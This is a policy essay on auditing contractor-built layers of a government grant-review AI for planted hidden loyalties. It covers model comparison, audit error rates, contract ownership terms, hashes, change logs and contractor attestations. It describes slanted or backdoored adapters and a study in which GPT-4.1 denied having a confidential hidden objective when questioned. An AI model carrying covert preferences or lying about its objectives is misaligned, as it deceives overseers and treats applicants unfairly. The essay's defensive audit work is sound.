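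The auditor must also have the right base model. A subcontractor might start from a version that another firm has already tuned and give it the original's name. A checksum would expose this if the weights are open. An approximate match may sometimes be good enough. Minder and colleagues compared some fine-tuned models with an earlier version of the model, from before chat training, and their agent did about as well as it did with the proper starting point. But these were monotonous fine-tunes, which leave the clearest traces.

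### Why the whole system still needs testing

An adapter that behaves well when tested on its own can still behave badly in the setting where it is normally used. Several of the harmful models that Egler and colleagues made looked fairly safe on the standard test, but complied with the same requests once the researchers used the system prompt from the training data, added the trigger, or wrote in the code the model had learned. An auditor who tests the grant adapter with a blank system prompt could miss a preference that depends on the real one.

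The loyalty might also be in the system prompt, and asking the model is a poor way to find out. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave GPT-4.1 secret instructions alongside its ordinary task. In one case, it had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. The system prompt included an instruction to keep this confidential. When questioned afterwards, the model denied every time that it had a hidden objective.

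They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples, half of which showed a model getting a fact wrong and admitting it when asked. After that, the model nearly always disclosed the secret instruction and rarely reported one that didn't exist. Its score, which counts both misses and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0 to 0.98. But an auditor who has permission to retrain a contractor's model can surely also read its system prompt, which is quicker and doesn't rely on the model's honesty. The technique would be more useful for finding objectives trained into the weights, but none of the four tasks in the experiment included one.

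Model comparison does not detect slants in the other layers. For example, the ranking rule that added 0.08 to discouraging precedents changes neither W nor BA. To find it by testing, an auditor could replace one layer at a time with a plain substitute and rerun the same applications. The grant assistant has five layers on top of the base model (adapter, system prompt, index, guardrails and scaffold), so testing the full system and five versions with one layer replaced would take six runs. At 2,000 applications per run and ten cents a draft, that costs $1,200.

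Replacing one layer at a time would show which layer causes a difference in scores, if only one does. When two layers produce the slant together, as with the "priority" tags and the instruction to give them extra weight, replacing either one removes the whole effect, and the auditor might blame an innocent subcontractor. Testing all 32 combinations of the five layers would cost $6,400 and would show that the slant requires both.

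### What a clean result is worth

An auditor who runs 30,000 prompts and finds no sign of a hidden loyalty can say with 95% confidence that the behaviour appears in fewer than one in 10,000 prompts of that kind, provided the auditor would have recognised it. The result doesn't extend to other kinds of prompt, later versions of the adapter, or layers that weren't running during the test.

How much an audit should change anyone's mind depends on how common hidden loyalties are, which nobody knows. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 contractor adapters have one, and an audit catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the honest adapters, roughly the rates Egler and colleagues achieved for a different kind of harm.

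| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters with a hidden loyalty | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Honest adapters | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 610 | 9,390 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,390 adapters that pass, 80 have a loyalty, or about 0.9%, so passing the audit reduces the risk from 2% by a little more than half. Of the 610 it flags, 120 have one, or about 20%. A flag is therefore a good reason to read the training file closely and retrain a clean adapter for comparison, but about four out of five accusations based on the flag alone would be wrong.

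A second audit by a different method would help. If the two audits' errors were unrelated, only 32 of the 200 disloyal adapters would pass both, and the risk among adapters that passed both would fall to about 0.4%. But the errors are probably related, because a subcontractor who uses only a few doctored reviews leaves less for a reader of the training file to find and may also leave a fainter trace in the weights.

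## Can an auditor obtain each layer and learn when it changes?

An auditor can't read a training file, compare an adapter with its base model or remove a ranking rule until someone hands over the files. The findings hold only while agency staff use the version the auditor examined. In the grant example, the agency has a fair claim to most of the layers above the base model. But it could own the adapter without having a copy, and the index subcontractor could re-tag documents without telling anyone.

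### Who owns the files

GSA's June draft divided ownership of an AI system's contents between the government and the contractor. The government would own "Data Inputs", which, in the text quoted by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, included system prompts, documents and knowledge bases submitted by the government or created for it. It would also own "Data Outputs", including the model's answers, metadata and logs. "Custom Developments", roughly whatever a contractor builds or alters for the contract, would become government property as soon as the contractor created them. The contractor would keep its "Background Data", meaning content and intellectual property it already had.

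The definitions of Data Inputs and Background Data both include knowledge bases, so two lawyers could classify the same document index differently. The October clause changed the definitions in the contractors' favour. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, Background Data now includes material "developed independently of" the contract, even after the award, and Data Outputs exclude any Background Data underlying them.

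On a plain reading of these terms, the claims in the grant example would be roughly as follows.

| File | Government's claim | Likely reason for refusing a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model weights | None | They belong to the developer |
| Adapter | Strong, as a custom development | The tuning service does not release it |
| Training examples | Strong for the agency's past reviews, weaker for invented ones | The subcontractor says it made them independently of the contract |
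| System prompt | Strong | It includes text the prime contractor uses for other customers |
| Document index | Strong for the agency's documents, weaker for the ranking code | The code is the subcontractor's own product |
| Guardrails | Strong for the settings, none for the filter | The filter is the cloud host's product |
| Agent scaffold | Strong only if the prime contractor wrote it for this contract | Trade secrets |
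| Logs | Strong for drafts, weaker for technical records | Nobody kept them |

Owning a layer may be of little use to the agency. With an adapter for a closed model, for example, the prime contractor never holds the file and can't deliver what its own supplier won't release. The agency might do better to ask the host to run the comparison and send the auditor the results.

The training examples matter more to an auditor than any other file, and the agency's claim to them is uncertain. For example, if the tuning subcontractor made up reviews as training examples for this contract, they were "created for" the government. But the subcontractor can call them Background Data if it wrote them a year earlier for a range of grant-review products. An agency can avoid this dispute by listing the complete training file as something the contractor must deliver.

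The Coalition didn't want GSA to give the government ownership of reusable material such as prompt libraries, workflow templates, connectors and the code that directs an agent. That objection is reasonable, because a firm that serves ten agencies can't give one of them exclusive use of its ordinary methods. The Coalition proposed instead that the government could use, modify and redistribute custom work while the contractor kept the right to use it too. That would work just as well for an auditor, who needs permission to read and run the files but not exclusive ownership of them.

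### What a contractor can withhold

The June draft's documentation terms would not have given an auditor many of these files. They covered existing documents that were enough to show compliance, and Crowell & Moring noted that the draft exempted trade secrets. A firm would claim that exemption first for its source code and weights, so an auditor might get a diagram of the retrieval pipeline but not the line of code that adds 0.08 to discouraging precedents.

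An agency can protect a contractor's legitimate secrets and still audit its code. It could send an auditor to read the code on the contractor's premises, or have the contractor deposit a copy with an escrow agent who releases it only in a dispute. Software buyers have used escrow for decades, usually in case a supplier goes bankrupt. The agency should settle these terms before it awards the contract, when it has the most bargaining power.

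If the contractor keeps the files, the agency can still test the running system. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post aimed mainly at private buyers, reports that the October clause lets the government run its own benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users, and requires the contractor to make best efforts to supply the tools. Testing the deployed system largely resolves the concern that tests of "the LLM" might leave out the system prompt and the index, though such tests remain black-box.

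A contractor can't hand over logs it never recorded. The October clause requires a summary of the system's intermediate actions, its choices between models and its retrieval sources, but only to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. When the scaffold requests three drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, the government probably owns the two discarded drafts because they are model output, but this requirement doesn't oblige the prime contractor to save them.

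The June draft also called for audit logs that would track processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". This protects applicants' secrets, but such a log might show only that the assistant retrieved five passages at 10:04. If the log also recorded each candidate passage's identifier and similarity score, an auditor could learn much more from it, and it would still contain none of the text.

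Closing out the contract can destroy the rest of the evidence. The October clause requires contractors to permanently delete government data and custom developments, and Zava quotes it as naming "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". Contractors must also delete copies, backups and derivatives, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Deletion is good practice for confidential data, but if a rival of the biotechnology company complained a year after the contract ended, the adapter that scored its application might no longer exist. The June draft required contractors to keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, but this would not help if nobody had noticed an incident. The agency needs to take copies, or order the contractor to keep them, before closeout.

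### Rights in defence contracts

In defence contracts, the government's rights depend mainly on who paid for the work. For software and technical data that the contractor does not sell commercially, the standard clauses give the government unlimited rights if it paid for all the development. If both sides paid, the government can generally use the work for its own purposes but not commercially. If only the contractor paid, the government's rights are much narrower. For commercial software, the Pentagon usually accepts the licence that other customers get, as long as it is lawful and meets the Pentagon's needs.

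If the Army bought the grant assistant and paid for all the tuning, it would have a good claim to unlimited rights in the adapter, though the contractor could keep using it. A commercial agent platform under the assistant would come with its ordinary licence, which might not let an auditor see the source code. The Coalition pointed to these defence rules, and their civilian equivalent, as the model GSA should have followed.

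The definitions in these clauses don't fit AI well. They describe software as programs, source code and related material that would let someone reproduce the program, and they treat databases separately. An adapter is a file of numbers that a training program produced, so a contractor could dispute which category it belongs to and therefore what the government may do with it. A contract that names the adapter, training examples and prompts would prevent most of these disputes.

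The government can also have rights in a file without receiving it, because a defence contract normally has to order delivery. If the contract includes the standard clause on deferred ordering, the government can still order software or technical data generated during the work for up to three years after accepting the main deliverables. An investigator who became suspicious late would be better off with that clause than with GSA's deletion rule, provided the contractor still had the file.

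### Which changes the agency hears about

The tuning subcontractor could replace the adapter the day after an audit. GSA's terms rely mainly on the contractor to report such changes.

| Event | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|
| A planned material change | 30 days' written notice in advance | Zava's account does not mention a general advance notice |
| A change that makes output more biased or less truthful, or weakens safeguards | Notice within seven days of identifying any such change | Notice within seven days of identifying a "material change" with such an effect |
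| Replacing a model | Reasonable efforts to give access to old and new together, for 30 days (major version) or 15 (minor) | The same |
| An outside provider retires its model | The prime contractor's general notice duties applied | Notice within five business days of hearing from the provider, and best efforts to give early access to the successor |

Under the June draft, a new adapter would probably have required 30 days' notice, because the draft covered "materially changing any LLMs" and an adapter changes the model's effective weights. Replacing the tuning subcontractor would also have required notice, because the draft named integrators among the firms whose replacement required it.

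It is less clear whether editing the system prompt would count. The examples in the June notice terms, as the Coalition quotes them, concern models, firms, data protection, FedRAMP status and foreign law, but they follow the word "including", so others are possible. A contracting officer could argue that new scoring instructions materially affect the service. The prime contractor could reply that it edits prompts every week and that none of the examples resembles a prompt edit. The law firm PilieroMazza's summary of the changes requiring notice lists routine model updates, new providers, FedRAMP changes and worsening bias or safety, but not prompts or indexes.

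Re-indexing is probably not a material change when it only adds this year's applications, and few agencies would want a month's warning each time. A new ranking rule or set of tags is closer to a rewritten prompt, because it changes which evidence the model receives. On the best reading of the June wording, a large change of either kind should count as material, but a contractor that didn't disclose one could reasonably argue otherwise. An agency could avoid this dispute by stating in its own contract that any edit that changes draft scores is material.

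The seven-day rule looks broader because it is triggered by a change's effect. A prompt edit that made the assistant favour one company would increase bias, whatever the edit was called. But the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the problem. A disloyal integrator would not report itself, and an honest prime contractor deceived by its subcontractor would not know there was anything to report. The 0.08 rule could therefore stay in place for the whole contract without the seven-day period ever starting.

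Requiring advance notice of every edit could also delay the repair of a security flaw. Jenner & Block note that the June draft accepted notice as soon as practicable when a change was unplanned or followed a security emergency. If a system recorded every change automatically, the contractor could make repairs quickly and still tell the agency what had changed.

Some changes start with the developer. In an example from Zava, Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. If a prime contractor took the full five business days to pass on such a notice, the agency would have 54 days left. That is a tight schedule for the grant assistant, because the adapter BA is a correction to one particular W and the tuning subcontractor would have to train a new adapter for the successor model. The audit of the old adapter would provide little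 evidence about the new one.

### Inventories of components

The auditor first needs to know which files exist. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists a program's components with their versions and suppliers. When someone finds a flaw in a library, the buyer can search the list to see whether the program uses it. Two common SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also describe models and datasets, and a list that includes these is often called a machine-learning or AI bill of materials. An entry for the grant assistant might name the base model and its version, the adapter, the training dataset and the embedding model.

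The list can reveal problems that a contract file would not. If the tuning subcontractor started from a model that another firm had already tuned, an accurate list would name that version. But the subcontractor writes its own entry, and it could accurately describe its training data as "5,000 past grant reviews" even if someone had raised the scores by half a point.

Federal policy encourages these lists but does not require them everywhere. In August 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a draft update to its minimum contents for SBOMs that added a hash for each component. In January 2026, the Office of Management and Budget withdrew its government-wide rules on software security and let agencies set their own requirements according to risk, which can include providing an SBOM on request. An agency buying the grant assistant would therefore need to require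 a full AI inventory, covering datasets and adapters, in its own contract. NIST's 2024 guidance on developing generative AI securely recommends tracking the origin of training data and protecting the integrity of weights, but it is voluntary unless a contract or policy adopts it.

### Signatures and hashes

A hash is a checksum that is very hard to forge. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing one character of the system prompt produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

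A cryptographic signature links the hash to whoever signed it. The tuning subcontractor would compute a hash for each file in the adapter, list the hashes in a manifest and sign the manifest with a private key. Before loading the adapter, the cloud host would recompute the hashes, compare them with the manifest and check the signature with the matching public key. If anyone had altered a file after the subcontractor signed the manifest, one of these checks would fail.

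The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tools in April 2025. The tools can sign a set of model files of any format and size, with the option of using Sigstore, a service that records signatures in a public log. Using the tools is voluntary, but defence suppliers may face firmer rules because the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI contractors that addresses supply-chain risks and tampering.

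A signature proves only that a file has not changed since the key holder signed it. If the subcontractor trained the half point into the adapter before signing it, every later signature check would pass. The signature would still help an investigation, because it would rule out a later swap at the cloud host and make it hard for the subcontractor to deny having delivered that file.

Signing the adapter also leaves out the other layers. An agency could cover those by asking for one hash of the whole configuration. If H is the hash function and ‖ means placing values end to end, then

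R = H( H(adapter) ‖ H(prompt) ‖ H(index) ‖ H(guardrail settings) ‖ H(scaffold) ‖ base model version ).

The system would store R beside every draft score, and the agency would keep each configuration's list of component hashes. Suppose the auditor examined one configuration, and the prime contractor edited the prompt after the assistant had used that configuration to score 1,300 of the year's 2,000 applications. The logs would show a new R for the other 700, so the agency would know which drafts the audit didn't cover. It could then compare the two lists of hashes and see that only the prompt had changed.

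If software assembles the prompt separately for each request, the hash should cover the template and the code that fills it in, and the log should also record a hash of the final text. Some indexing methods use randomness, so rebuilding a vector index from the same documents can produce a different file. It is better to hash the passages, tags, embedding model and ranking settings than the index file. If the system arranges the passage hashes in a tree, where each branch holds a hash of the two below it, an auditor can find one altered passage among 60,000 in about 16 steps.

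An agency using a closed model usually can't hash the base weights, so it has to rely on the version name and on the developer not changing what that name refers to.

Hashes also help when a contractor withholds its scaffold as a trade secret. The contractor could still give the agency a hash of the scaffold each time the scaffold changed. In a later dispute, the contractor would have to produce code that matched the hash, so it couldn't quietly substitute a cleaner version.

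All this depends on who computes the hash. If the prime contractor's software reports R, it could keep reporting the audited value while running something else. The cloud host is better placed to compute the hash for the parts it runs, and an agency could occasionally copy the live configuration and compute R itself.

### Change logs and what FedRAMP covers

A hash shows that the prompt changed, but an auditor needs the change log to learn who changed it and why. Most software teams already keep one in their code repository, where each entry records the author, the time and the exact lines altered. The contract can require the team to keep prompts, tags and ranking rules there too, instead of on a settings page. The log should also update automatically. xAI updated its history of Grok's prompts by hand, and that history was incomplete.

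An administrator might delete an awkward entry from an ordinary log. Chaining the entries makes this detectable. Each new code combines the previous code with the new entry,

Lₙ = H( Lₙ₋₁ ‖ entry n ),

so removing or rewriting an old entry changes every code after it. If the agency saves the latest code each week, the contractor can't revise the history before that point without detection. The method doesn't reveal a change that nobody logged, which is another reason to compare the log with the values of R stored beside the drafts.

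FedRAMP authorisation requires some of this record-keeping. Its security requirements come from a NIST catalogue, and at the moderate and high levels the traditional requirements include reviewing, approving and documenting configuration changes. An assessor checks the controls before authorisation, and the provider must keep monitoring them and report significant changes to the service. According to PilieroMazza, staying within the required FedRAMP level would have satisfied the rules in GSA's June draft on keeping government data separate from other customers' data.

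An authorisation applies only inside a stated boundary. For the grant assistant, the cloud host's authorisation covers the host's service, including the servers that run the model. It doesn't cover the prompt, index and scaffold that the prime contractor builds on top, although these can rely on the host's controls. The agency must separately approve the security of the assembled system, or the prime contractor can seek the assistant's own authorisation as a cloud service.

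In either case, the assessor would check whether changes went through an approval process. The 0.08 rule could have an author, a date, a ticket and an approver. Its author would explain in the ticket that the rule warns reviewers about mistakes common among newcomers, and an approver with no reason to compare the rule's effects on different companies would probably approve it.

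## Can contractors' own assurances be relied on?

The ticket that approves the 0.08 rule is one of many assurances an agency gets from its contractors. Under GSA's October clause, a prime contractor can rely partly on attestations from its subcontractors, and whoever notices a harmful change makes the first report. Nobody seems to have published a study of how accurate such statements are for adapters, prompts or document indexes. The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity, where defence contractors have promised for years to follow a detailed standard. Government auditors checked a few of them and found that they often hadn't followed it.

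### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) that since 2016 the Defense Department has required contractors to meet 110 security requirements when they hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. For several years, the department usually had no assurance that a firm met these requirements beyond the firm's acceptance of a contract that contained them.

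The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) covered ten contractors. Auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with defence contracts worth $1 million or more, then dropped 17 because the contract had expired or the firm kept no controlled unclassified information on its own systems. They added one firm from an earlier audit to the remaining nine. One of the ten used government equipment, so the auditors looked only at how it had handled a security incident.

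They found weaknesses at every firm. Seven did not consistently require a second proof of identity, such as a token, at login. Seven allowed weak passwords, and six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities. If the auditors had drawn nine firms at random and found a weakness at all nine, they could have said with 95% confidence that at least

0.05^(1/9) ≈ 72%

of contractors had one. But the sample was not random, so it doesn't support that estimate. One weakness is also a low bar when there are 110 requirements.

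The firms' explanations are more useful here than the counts. A system administrator at one contractor said that requiring a second proof of identity was a financial hardship and not standard for small businesses. An official at another thought the locks on the building made it unnecessary. They had decided that part of the standard did not apply to them, which does not sound like fraud, and no contracting officer had asked them about it. The inspector general found that contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance, before or after award, and did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

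Checking did some good, and one contractor set up two-step login during the audit. But finding a problem did not guarantee a fix. In the incident case, the contractor itself found classified information on unclassified systems. Neither the contractor nor the Defense Threat Reduction Agency acted promptly, and the information stayed unprotected for almost two years.

By late 2023, the inspector general had completed five audits of this kind and assisted five Justice Department investigations, according to a summary on JD Supra. Investigations tend to start with a suspicion, so they can show what goes wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

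### Outside assessment and its suspension

In response to the 2019 audit, the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to confirm that contractors had done what they promised. At Level 1, firms with the least sensitive information assess themselves every year. At Level 2, which covers the 110 requirements, firms holding defence-related information need an assessment by an accredited private company every three years. Government assessors carry out Level 3 assessments. At all three levels, the firm must also affirm each year that it still complies.

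The department planned to introduce the programme in four phases.

| Phase | Planned start | What it would add | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessments | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Assessments by private companies | Suspended |
| 3 | 10 November 2027 | Government assessments for Level 3 | Suspended |
| 4 | 10 November 2028 | A certification level in every defence contract | Suspended |

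On 13 July 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended Phase 2 four months before it was due to start. The suspension also covers the later milestones, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). In a memorandum quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, the department blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", which it said were driving small firms out of defence work.

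The shortage was foreseeable. The department relies on about 200,000 companies, and by December 2025 the programme had 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 could lead an assessment. GAO found in March that the department had not documented how it would cope if private capacity fell short. (GAO reviewed the programme's planning and did not inspect any contractor's systems.)

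The complaint about cost is harder to judge. The department had estimated that an assessment would cost about $4,000 to $118,000, depending on the type. It then asked industry for comments, and internal summaries covered 997 responses. Respondents often cited the cost of software licences, specialised systems and paperwork, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a vendor's account of reporting by Federal News Network. Some objected to the price of outside assessments, but much of the expense seems to come from meeting requirements that firms had already promised to meet.

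Opinions differ roughly according to people's interests. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said more than half of respondents supported the pause. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, who formerly held that post, argued against loosening the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has a stake in the outcome, called the programme's private-sector approach "the converse of bureaucracy".

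By the end of October a task force had discussed restarting a narrower Phase 2, but the department had approved nothing. In the meantime it relies on self-assessments and a few government-led checks. Davies conceded that how to prove contractors' compliance is "still something that we need to resolve for". She also objected that certification shows a firm's security only at a single point in time. This is true of certification and of adapter audits, but it is a reason to check more often.

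### How far the comparison holds

The contracting arrangements for AI layers are much the same and involve some of the same firms. A prime contractor passes terms down to subcontractors it may not inspect, and a contracting officer with little technical help receives the paperwork.

Most of the cybersecurity failures the auditors found look like thrift or neglect, whereas someone has to plant a secret loyalty on purpose. The cybersecurity record is therefore weak evidence of how many contractors would betray a customer. But it does show that firms can sign up to a standard and miss parts of it for years without the government finding out, which suggests that a betrayal could also go unnoticed.

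AI attestations are likely to be less reliable than cybersecurity attestations for two reasons. First, a contractor with weak passwords has its own reason to fix them, because it is likely to be hacked, whereas a contractor that has planted a preference in a model benefits from leaving it there. Second, AI attestations are harder to check. An assessor can see whether a login requires a token, but adapters have no agreed checklist like the 110 items used in cybersecurity, and the best published audits of fine-tuned models miss about 40% of the harmful ones.

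### A signed form for software

The government tried something closer to AI attestation with ordinary software. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to use software only from producers who attested that they followed secure development practices. The form, ready in 2024, asked a senior company official to sign statements about practices such as protecting the build environment, tracking where components came from and checking for vulnerabilities.

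These statements described how the company worked, so a firm could follow every listed practice and still ship a flawed program. The tuning subcontractor in the grant example could probably have signed truthfully, even though one employee had doctored reviews.

The rules also had a gap for contractors' custom work. Under a 2023 revision, an agency could treat software that a contractor wrote under its supervision as the agency's own, and then nobody had to sign the form. A custom agent scaffold might have qualified for this exemption.

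An executive order that President Biden signed in January 2025 would have required companies to submit evidence with their attestations, so that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could validate them and failures could be referred to the Justice Department. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the attestation requirement as well. It said the process was unproven and burdensome, put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from tailoring their own requirements and neglected insecure hardware. Agencies may still ask for the attestation form.

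"Unproven" is a fair description, since the government never established whether software covered by signed forms was safer. But it dropped the checks that might have answered that question before it dropped the form.

### Why a prime contractor might not look

Suppose the prime contractor on the grant assistant discovers that its subcontractor's adapter favours the biotechnology company. The contractor would probably have to report the breach, replace the adapter, perhaps rescore a year of applications, and explain to the agency why it chose that subcontractor. It might lose the contract, and a poor performance rating could hurt its next bid. The agency and the rival applicants would get most of the benefit of the report.

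A prime contractor that planted the preference itself won't report it, and attestations from subcontractors don't help, because that same contractor collects them.

Even an honest prime contractor has a reason not to search very hard. Say that a proper examination of the adapter costs $50,000, that 2% of adapters have a hidden loyalty, and that dealing with one costs the firm $400,000. If the examination always worked, the expected cost of looking would be

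$50,000 + 0.02 × $400,000 = $58,000.

A firm that skips the examination spends nothing now and can sign its attestation in good faith. These figures are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them. As long as the agency neither requires the examination nor pays for it, a careful bidder has to charge more than a careless one.

### The threat of the False Claims Act

Defenders of self-certification reply that contractors risk heavy penalties if they lie to the government. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A private person with evidence can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of any money recovered. In 2021 the Justice Department began applying the law to cybersecurity through its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative. Crusius (2023) writes in *Department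 of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* that one of the initiative's main purposes is to investigate contractors that certify their own compliance.

In March 2025, MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had scored itself 104 for the 110 requirements, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. The company did not correct the figure in the government's database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena.

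A second settlement is closer to the AI case because it concerned a product. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold agencies systems with software vulnerabilities and misrepresented their security. The government contended that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. By the same reasoning, an agency might not have to prove that a slanted assistant had changed any particular grant, as long as the contractor knew its statements were false and they mattered to the decision to pay.

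The suspension of CMMC makes this law more important for defence firms. Skadden's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) calls the exposure "if anything, sharper" now that self-assessment is the primary mechanism, and the law blog Byte Back (2026) warns that a firm's score could become "Exhibit A" in an investigation.

The threat should deter a prime contractor from hiding a fault it has found. If the agency has paid $2 million for the grant assistant and a court treats the whole sum as the loss, the firm could owe $6 million. Keeping quiet to save $400,000 would then be a bad bet if the chance of exposure were above

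$400,000 / $6,000,000 ≈ 6.7%.

Several people would usually know about the fault, and any of them could earn about $900,000 or more by reporting it. This is probably the best protection an agency has against a loyalty the prime contractor planted, since the firm's staff may be the only witnesses. The protection is weaker when one person doctors the training examples alone or has an AI system write them.

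The law does much less about faults that nobody has found. It covers firms that act in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth, so a contractor can't simply refuse to look. But whether a firm was reckless depends partly on what careful firms normally do, and they have no settled practice of reading a subcontractor's training examples or retraining a clean adapter for comparison. A prime contractor that checked references and security certificates would therefore have a decent defence. Even the settlements depended on what the contractors knew. MORSECORP's position became much harder to defend once its consultant had reported, but an honest manager at the tuning subcontractor has no such report.

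The cybersecurity record already includes contractors that tried to comply but couldn't tell what had happened on their own networks. Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents to the Pentagon. In 84 of those incidents, according to the inspector general, the contractors could not determine whether private information was involved.

A contractor's attestation is more useful when it is specific enough to check. "We used best efforts to vet our subcontractors" is hard to prove false. It is easier to test a statement that the firm compared the score in every training example with the agency's original, found no unexplained differences, and delivered the file with a particular hash. Someone has to do the comparison before signing that statement, and an investigator can repeat it later. An agency could ask for statements this specific now, at least for examples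 drawn from its own records.

### "Buying blind"

A 2026 law article from George Washington University treats reliance on contractors' word as a corruption risk. It argues that federal policy has sped up AI purchases while narrowing regulatory oversight, which leaves "regulation by contract" as the main safeguard. Because the contracts lack adequate transparency, audit rights and testing requirements, the government is "buying blind", and weaknesses at the time of purchase become risks in operation. The article favours practical reforms, starting with the easiest to put in place, and warns that change will get harder as agencies grow dependent on particular suppliers.

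"Blind" is about right for an agency that never uses its right to test the deployed system, but slightly too strong for one that does. The emphasis on corruption is also useful for contractors' layers. Procurement law has long dealt with bribery and conflicts of interest, and paying a subcontractor to add half a point to one company's scores would be a new way of committing a familiar offense.

The article also rejects the assumption that governance holds back innovation, and says that fair markets and public trust depend on governance. The suspension of CMMC suggests that this is true only of some kinds of governance. If small firms can't afford a required outside assessment, or can't find an assessor, they may leave, and the requirement may then lose political support. A contract for the grant assistant could begin with something much cheaper, such as having agency staff check the scores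 in the training file against their own records.
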